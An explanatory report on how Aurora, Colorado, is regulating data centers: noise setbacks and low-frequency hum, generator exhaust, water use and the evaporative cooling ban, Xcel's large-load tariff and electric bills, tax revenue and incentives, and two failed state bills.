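Suppose a data center produces a hum of 70 decibels at 63 hertz and a higher-pitched sound of 50 decibels at 1,000 hertz. The hum counts as only 44 A-weighted decibels, and the two sounds together measure about 51. Removing the hum would lower the reading by less than 1 decibel, though neighbors would notice a great difference.

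The weighting is a fair guide to how loud a quiet hum seems outdoors but a poorer one to what people hear in bed. Walls and windows block high pitches much better than low ones, so the hum makes up more of the sound indoors. The hum can also rattle windows.

Distance also makes the sound quieter but deeper. Between 750 feet and half a mile, the air absorbs a few decibels at 1,000 hertz and almost nothing at 63. Barriers do not help much either, because a 63-hertz sound wave is about 18 feet long and bends around most walls. The landscape buffers in Gardner's resolution could hide a data center from view, but a strip of trees would barely reduce its hum.

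A low-frequency standard can address this by setting a separate limit for each octave band, a range of pitches in which the highest has twice the frequency of the lowest. Staff in Aurora, Illinois, proposed such limits and explained why they are hard to measure. Enforcing them in northeastern Aurora, Colorado, would also be difficult because trucks on E-470 and planes at the airport make a lot of low-frequency noise. A technician would have to distinguish the data center's hum from this noise, perhaps by measuring late at night and comparing the results with a baseline study.

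If the council limits only vibration in the ground, it might not solve the problem the Illinois resident described. Vibration from machinery usually fades quickly in soil, so at several hundred feet people are more likely to feel low-frequency sound that travels through the air and shakes their walls.

### Exhaust follows the wind

Cooling noise is constant, but diesel backup generators run intermittently, during tests, power cuts and some restrictions on the electricity supply. Michael Grassmick of QTS said the company is limited in how often and how long it may run its generators. Average pollution over a year may therefore be low even where a long power cut, with dozens of engines running at once, would expose neighbors to a lot of exhaust.

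The sound formula does not apply to exhaust. A house half a mile downwind can receive more exhaust than one 750 feet upwind. Exhaust from a tall stack can also pass over the nearest homes and reach the ground farther away. Exhaust thins out as it travels, so a longer setback generally helps, but no single distance is safe for every site.

Cleaner generator engines reduce exhaust for people at any distance. The strictest federal standard for large diesel generators, Tier 4, allows roughly a tenth of the nitrogen oxides that the older Tier 2 standard does, but federal rules generally let emergency generators meet Tier 2 instead. A potential amendment in Montgomery County, Maryland, would add a Tier 4 requirement to the county's rules for data centers. Such a requirement could reduce residents' exposure to exhaust more than another few hundred feet of distance would, but it wouldn't reduce fan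 noise.

### The measurements Aurora lacks

The calculations above show how much quieter a data center becomes with distance, but finding out how loud it is to begin with requires measurements at a working site. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published measurements of noise or generator exhaust around Aurora's nine data centers, or whether the council had any when it considered a distance of 750 feet.

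The Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust* attributes a near-complete loss of public trust in data center development to a lack of monitoring and reporting. It recommends that Colorado require reports on electricity and water use, along with monitoring at the edge of each site.

Other cities have acted on weaker evidence than measurements. A moratorium ordinance in Savannah, Georgia, states that cooling systems make substantial high- and low-frequency sound 24 hours a day and may harm nearby residents' health and quality of life. This explains why the city acted, but it does not establish how far the sound carries. The complaints in Illinois are better evidence that people living near a data center can find the noise hard to bear, but they cannot show whether a distance of 750 feet would have been enough.

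The QTS campus would be a good place to measure how far noise and generator exhaust carry. The city could place microphones at 750 feet, 1,500 feet and half a mile, record for several weeks, including hot afternoons and still nights, and report each octave band separately. It could also measure nitrogen dioxide and soot downwind during generator tests. Horton's request in August for a closer look at noise could have led to such a study, and the pause leaves time for one before September 2027.

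### Distances elsewhere

Setbacks elsewhere are hard to compare because they apply to different things. Phoenix requires a landscaped strip 30 feet wide around the edge of a data center site, according to the AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. A strip that narrow can improve the view from the street but barely reduces noise.

Aurora, Illinois, set its distances by type of equipment. The Daily Herald reports 1,000 feet for generators and ground-level chillers, and 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers. The longer distance for rooftop chillers makes sense because their sound passes over fences and low walls. A proposal for 2,640 feet failed.

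The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the technology industry, recommends a distance of at least 2,640 feet where a city must allow data centers in a district bordering a residential zone.

| Distance | Where it comes from | Noise compared with 750 feet (small source) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 750 feet | Proposed minimum in Aurora, Colorado | Same |
| 1,000 feet | Aurora, Illinois: generators and ground-level chillers | 2.5 decibels lower |
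| 1,500 feet | Aurora, Illinois: rooftop chillers | 6 decibels lower |
| 2,640 feet | AI Now Institute's minimum; rejected in Aurora, Illinois; outer limit for hearings in the Colorado proposal | 10.9 decibels lower |

The Colorado minimum is shorter than either Illinois distance, but it could be stricter for some sites. The Illinois distances apply to the noisy equipment, so a building can stand closer to homes if its chillers and generators are far enough back. The Colorado proposal would require the data center itself to be at least 750 feet from homes. But if the city measures only from the building's walls, a developer could put the chillers between the building and the homes, within 750 feet of the homes.

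Some cities rely more on case-by-case decisions. In July 2025, Mesa, Arizona, introduced an ordinance that lets the council allow data centers through a special overlay on certain industrial districts, with standards for location, screening and noise (City of Mesa, 2025). This lets officials consider each site's layout, but developers and neighbors know less in advance about what the city will accept.

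### Where 750 feet is a compromise

Noise declines gradually with distance and is almost the same at 800 feet as at 700, so 750 feet is not a natural boundary. The figure seems to be a compromise between council members who wanted more distance and members who had asked for less. In August, Wiles hoped for larger setbacks, and in December she called 750 feet a good compromise. The request for smaller buffers suggests that staff first proposed a longer distance, but this is unconfirmed.

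The main drawback of a longer setback is that it rules out more land. Around a square mile of housing, a 750-foot setback closes about 400 acres to data centers. A half-mile setback closes nearly 1,800 acres and lowers the noise at the nearest house by about 11 more decibels. That may be acceptable in a city with as much open land as Aurora, as Wiles's remark about industrial and warehouse land implies. But neighborhoods are scattered across the east side, and half-mile zones around all of them could overlap and leave developers with few sites near the highways and power lines they need.

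The proposal requires a hearing for data centers between 750 feet and half a mile from homes, but doesn't ban them. The Planning and Zoning Commission could approve a small, quiet data center at 800 feet and refuse a large one at 2,000. It could also require a developer to move the chillers to the far side of the building or install cleaner generators.

How well this works depends on noise standards the council has not yet written. The commission's current criteria for a conditional use set no limit for low-frequency hum. Without one, a developer's consultant could show that a project meets the city's general noise limit, and neighbors would have to argue that it will disturb them anyway.

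## Water, electricity and tax revenue

A setback reduces the noise and exhaust that reach a house, but a data center needs about the same amount of water and electricity wherever it is in Aurora. City officials have published enough figures to check the claims about water, but those about electric bills and tax revenue are harder to verify.

### How much water the data centers use

Aurora's nine data centers together account for 0.3 percent of the city's annual water demand, and each uses about 500,000 gallons a month on average, Sentinel Colorado reports from the city's water utility. These figures are consistent, since nine centers at that rate use 54 million gallons a year, or 0.32 percent of the city's roughly 16.8 billion gallons. That total is based on 400,000 people and Aurora Water's figure of 115 gallons per person per day. Because all these numbers come from the utility, their agreement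 is not independent confirmation.

An average data center uses as much water in a month as about 330 people use indoors. By the utility's figures, an average golf course uses twice that monthly amount in a day. The Colorado Municipal League's *Research Corner*, citing The Denver Post, gives a range of 1 acre-foot to 40 acre-feet (about 13 million gallons) a year for 14 centers in Denver and Aurora.

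Most of the water the data centers use goes to landscaping, not cooling. The two QTS centers use 300,000 gallons in their cooling system, which is probably the amount needed to fill it, since the same water circulates indefinitely. In June, Amy Wiles suggested dropping the landscaping requirements for data centers because the plants need so much water. Curtis Gardner's August resolution called for landscape buffers, which could increase water use unless the plants need little irrigation.

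The Center Square cites a far higher estimate from a Florida association, 1 million to 5 million gallons a day for a large data center like the one under construction in Aurora. Even at 1 million gallons a day, that campus would use nearly seven times as much water as the utility reports for all nine centers combined. The estimate probably assumes evaporative cooling, which QTS does not use.

### What the ban on evaporative cooling changes

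Removing one megawatt of heat by evaporation takes about 9,400 gallons of water a day. If the QTS campus ran at its full 160 megawatts and cooled itself entirely by evaporation, it would use about 1.5 million gallons a day. That is 3.3 percent of the city's demand, or ten times what all nine centers use now.

A closed-loop system like the one at QTS pumps liquid past the servers and then through outdoor coils cooled by fans. On hot days, chillers, which work like large refrigerators, have to do some of the cooling. Because the fans and chillers run on electricity, saving water this way uses more electricity, a trade-off that Colorado Springs Utilities also describes.

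If dry cooling added 10 percent to a 160-megawatt center's demand, the extra 16 megawatts would be enough for about 17,600 homes, based on Xcel's figure of 1,100 homes per megawatt. A ban on evaporative cooling therefore shifts part of the burden from the city's water supply to an electricity grid that the city does not control.

The ban the council passed on 14 September applies to future data centers, Sentinel Colorado reports. It probably exempts those already in the city's development process, which was the intent of Gardner's resolution. Nothing suggests that the nine existing centers have to replace their equipment.

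The text of the ban is unconfirmed, and which systems it covers could depend on how it defines evaporative cooling. A rule that only required a closed loop might allow systems that circulate liquid past the servers in a closed loop but then cool that liquid in a tower that evaporates water. Hybrid systems are also a difficult case because they evaporate water only when the weather is too hot for air cooling alone.

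A hybrid system may use little water over a year but a lot on the hottest days, when people are also watering their lawns. Pipes and treatment plants have to be large enough for those days. An annual figure like Aurora's 0.3 percent can therefore understate the strain from evaporative or hybrid cooling, though not from a system that needs almost no new water in summer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers' demand on public water systems, estimates that US data centers could need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030 if they keep using water as intensively as in 2024. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day.

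The ban probably changed little in practice. Shonnie Cline, deputy director of Aurora Water, said the city already did not permit new facilities that would rely on evaporative cooling, according to Cole's *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules*. In 2023, the utility created a tiered system that considers a project's total water use and how much of that water evaporates. The city added the system to its code in 2025. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Application Process for Large-Quantity Water Users* calls Aurora's rule a strong example, but says it allows projects above the thresholds if they take measures to save water. The September ban may have removed that option for projects that use evaporative cooling.

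Aurora has reason to count evaporation separately because the city can't recover water that leaves a cooling tower as vapor. Its Prairie Waters system captures water that goes down the drain and treats it so that it can return to the taps. The utility says that 95 percent of the city's water can be reused.

Denver has no such rule. Its water utility requires only that operators recycle cooling water at least once. Cole reports that the first phase of the CoreSite campus there will use an estimated 235,000 gallons a day. That is about 86 million gallons a year, or 60 percent more than Aurora's nine centers use combined. A Denver Water spokesperson said the utility does not know how much of that water would evaporate.

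Aurora's reservoirs were 39 percent full on 25 October (Aurora Water, 2026), so residents who raised the drought had good reason to worry about the city's supply. But stopping data centers would do little to refill the reservoirs. Outdoor irrigation accounts for about 40 percent of the city's demand, and cutting irrigation by 1 percent would save more water than closing all nine centers.

Will Toor, who directs the Colorado Energy Office, makes a similar point about the whole state. He told The Gazette that in ten years, cooling data centers might take about 6,000 acre-feet of water a year, or 0.1 percent of the roughly 6 million that Colorado consumes. Data centers' share of the state's electricity could reach 20 percent.

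### Who decides about electricity

Xcel supplies Aurora's power through a subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado, and the state's Public Utilities Commission, not the city, sets its rates. The council considered requiring data centers to use renewable or carbon-free energy, but opponents said energy sources were mainly a matter for Xcel and state regulators, The Center Square reports. Wiles wanted "a combination of both."

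She also supported public reporting of energy and water use, and a cost-benefit analysis for each proposed data center. These measures would give the council better information when it decided on zoning or incentives, but they would not change anyone's electric bill.

### Whether data centers raise electric bills

Nathan Steele of Xcel said that data centers do not raise rates and "pay their own way." Xcel has also told residents that customers pay only for the electricity they use. Each household is billed only for its own kilowatt-hours, but the price of each kilowatt-hour depends on what the utility spends to serve everyone.

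Suppose Xcel's existing customers cost C dollars a year to serve and use S kilowatt-hours, and a new data center adds a cost of c and uses s. The average cost per kilowatt-hour becomes:

(C + c) / (S + s)

The average rises if the data center costs more to serve per kilowatt-hour than existing customers do (c/s > C/S), and falls if it costs less. A data center can therefore lower other people's rates, for example by helping to pay for power lines with spare capacity. It can also raise them if the utility has to build expensive new power plants.

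Suppose a utility sells 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year at an average cost of 10 cents each. A 160-megawatt data center running at 80 percent of capacity adds about 1.12 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average rises to about 10.07 cents, and a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month pays about 43 cents more a month. If serving it costs 8 cents, the household saves about the same amount. The effect on a household is small for one campus but could be large for many.

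The average doesn't show what each kind of customer pays, because regulators can set different rates for each. For data centers, paying their own way would have to mean paying exactly what they add to costs, so that everyone else's rates stay the same.

Hollie Velasquez Horvath of Xcel listed grid equipment and its maintenance among the costs that data centers pay. She did not list power plants, which could be the largest cost. The Colorado Sun reported in April 2026 that Xcel's Colorado subsidiary expected large customers such as data centers to make up two-thirds of its new electricity demand.

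The Colorado Public Utilities Commission addressed the risk to customers before residents in Aurora raised it. Its 2025 decision approving about 6,000 megawatts of new generation added protections for customers against the risks of investing for large new loads. The commission also ordered Xcel to write a special tariff, a set of rates and terms for those large loads, because it was concerned that demand from data centers could push up rates.

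Xcel filed its proposal on 2 April 2026. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Xcel Energy Proposes "Large Load Tariff"* explains that customers that require 50 megawatts or more would have to pay for the transmission lines, substations, grid connections and new generating capacity needed to serve them. The tariff might also apply to new customers that require 20 to 50 megawatts.

The remaining risk is that a data center closes early or never uses as much power as it requested, and other customers have to pay for what Xcel built to serve it. Utilities can guard against this with exit fees, minimum bills, and "take-or-pay" terms, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of power even if it uses less.

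Montalbano argues in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers*, published by a free-market think tank, that strict terms might also lead data centers to bypass the grid and leave other customers paying more. Those customers would pay more if the data centers would otherwise have helped pay for equipment that Xcel needs anyway. A data center that generated its own power could also bring gas engines or turbines to Aurora, where residents already worry about exhaust from backup generators.

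The Colorado Public Utilities Commission was still handling the case when it issued *Decision No. C26-0396-I* (2026) on 10 June. An unsigned advocacy guide, *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026), was helping people prepare comments for the commission in October. There is no known final decision. Steele was therefore describing as settled, in September, something the commission was still trying to secure.

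Even if the commission approves the tariff, it will not cover every data center. According to the June decision, it would apply to new or expanded loads of at least 50 megawatts, so it probably would not cover the existing service to QTS unless the company expands. The Colorado Municipal League puts the average demand of the state's data centers at 18 to 40 megawatts, below the main threshold. Microsoft's project in Aurora would exceed that threshold if the rough estimate of 98 megawatts is right.

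Minnesota, where Xcel also operates, has gone further by legally requiring very large customers to pay the full costs they create. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission approved Xcel's proposed terms only after strengthening them, which is a reason to be cautious about Xcel's assurances in Colorado.

Xcel has a financial interest in the outcome because regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build. *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year* (Walton, 2026) reports that the company may add $10 billion to a $60 billion investment plan, partly to serve data centers. The plan covers all the states where Xcel operates, not just Colorado.

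There is no known independent estimate of how Aurora's data centers have affected household bills. Xcel attributes its recent rate increase requests to maintenance, renewable energy, protection against extreme weather and demand that would have risen even without data centers. Those causes could explain the increases so far, but data centers that have not yet opened could still have a larger effect.

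### What the $24 million covers

City manager Jason Batchelor put revenue from data centers at more than $24 million, but Sentinel Colorado does not report what period the figure covers or which taxes it includes.

The $24 million is probably a total for several years. The QTS campus paid $4.55 million in property taxes in 2026, and public schools receive part of that. At that rate, QTS would need more than five years to pay $24 million. The other eight centers are smaller, so property taxes alone are unlikely to bring the city $24 million a year.

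Sales and use taxes could make up much of the tax revenue. A use tax applies to goods that a company buys elsewhere and uses in the city. Data centers buy a lot of expensive equipment when they open and replace their servers every few years, so these taxes can bring in large sums each time.

How much the city depends on this revenue varies greatly with the period over which it is collected. Aurora's general fund, which pays for police, firefighters and other everyday services, is roughly $500 million a year.

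| If $24 million covers | Average per year | Share of a $500 million general fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $24 million | 4.8 percent |
| 5 years | $4.8 million | About 1 percent |
| 10 years | $2.4 million | About 0.5 percent |

It is also unclear whether the $24 million is before or after rebates. The city agreed to return 40 to 60 percent of QTS's sales and use taxes, up to about $19 million. If the $24 million consisted entirely of those taxes before the rebate, the city would keep $9.6 million to $14.4 million.

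A report by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, credits data centers with $1.36 billion in state and local taxes in Colorado in 2023. The Colorado Municipal League, which cites the report, counts 65 data centers in the state. That averages about $21 million per center in a single year, almost as much as Batchelor's figure for all of Aurora's centers. State taxes explain part of the gap, and the report may also count taxes from suppliers and employees.

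Lynn McKee of Georgia State University told Bloomberg Government, in *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*, that property taxes from data centers can equal about one-third of a rural county's budget in places unlikely to attract offices or shopping centers. In eastern Aurora, developers also want the land for houses and warehouses, so the city gains only the difference between what a data center pays in taxes and what another business on the same land would have paid.

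### The ban on tax incentives

The final form of the ban on tax incentives for data centers is unconfirmed, and so is whether the council has adopted it. Harford reported that the ban advanced on 9 November, which suggests that another vote was still to come.

Rebates like the one for QTS reduce the sales tax Aurora keeps from data centers. At the city's rate of 3.75 percent, $100 million of servers brings in $3.75 million, and a 40 to 60 percent rebate would return $1.5 million to $2.25 million of that. Supporters of a ban can argue that the city gives up this money needlessly, because companies want to build in Aurora anyway for its land and power.

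The ban may add little, as Alison Coombs objected, because the council already votes on each incentive and can refuse it. A later majority that supports incentives could probably repeal the ban. The ban would mainly make incentives harder to approve, because council members would have to overturn a general rule in public before they could help a particular company.

An outright ban on rebates would also take away something the city could offer in negotiations. For example, Wiles hoped Microsoft would move farther from homes, and a partial rebate could help pay for that change. It is unclear whether a ban would also affect the existing agreement with QTS, but the city would find it hard to withdraw from a contract it had already signed.

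Other governments have found incentives expensive and hard to track. At least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data center tax breaks, according to the group Good Jobs First (cited in Fortune, 2026). In Illinois, which publishes its losses, the number of exempt projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024.

### The two state bills that failed

In 2026 the Colorado legislature considered two bills on data centers. House Bill 1030 would have offered tax exemptions to attract them, while Senate Bill 102 would have regulated them without offering exemptions, at least at first.

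| | House Bill 1030 | Senate Bill 102 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales and use taxes | Exemption for 20 to 30 years | No exemption as introduced; sponsors later added an incentive |
| Electricity | Data centers must not raise other customers' costs | Data centers pay the full cost of their power and secure clean energy |
| Water | Closed-loop or similar cooling | Annual reporting of water use |
| Other conditions | $250 million of investment in five years; jobs paying at least 110 percent of the local average | Labor standards; agreements with some affected communities |
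| Outcome | Committee ended it 11 to 2 on 7 May | Committee ended it 9 to 0 on 11 May |

The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that legislative staff estimated House Bill 1030 would have cost the state at least $29 million a year. The lost revenue would have triggered a $106 million cut in tax credits for people with low incomes. Labor groups and the industry supported the bill, but months of talks with environmental groups failed. Its sponsor, Alex Valdez, asked the committee to drop the bill and called the result "a signal to industry that Colorado remains closed" (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

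Senate Bill 102 lasted four days longer. Its sponsor, Cathy Kipp, had delayed it in March over its cost to the state and opposition from construction unions, which feared that projects would move to Wyoming. Adding a tax incentive did not save it, according to KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026). Kipp asked for the bill to be postponed indefinitely, which ended it for the year.

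The failure of Senate Bill 102 matters more to Aurora than the failure of House Bill 1030. House Bill 1030 would probably not have removed the city's own sales tax, because home-rule cities in Colorado can set their own exemptions. Senate Bill 102 would have barred utilities from offering data centers discounted "economic development" rates and required utilities to protect other customers from higher costs. Aurora cannot pass either rule itself, so it now depends on the commission's tariff case for protection against higher rates. The commission can change a tariff more easily than the legislature can repeal a law.

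The city still controls zoning, noise limits, water service and its own tax incentives. It could also try to require the energy and water reporting that Wiles wanted, since no state law requires it. Kipp plans another bill in 2027, according to The Sum & Substance's *Death of second data-center bill ends all talk of incentives or safeguards*. The legislature normally finishes its session in May, so Aurora's council should know whether the bill passed more than four months before the pause is due to end.
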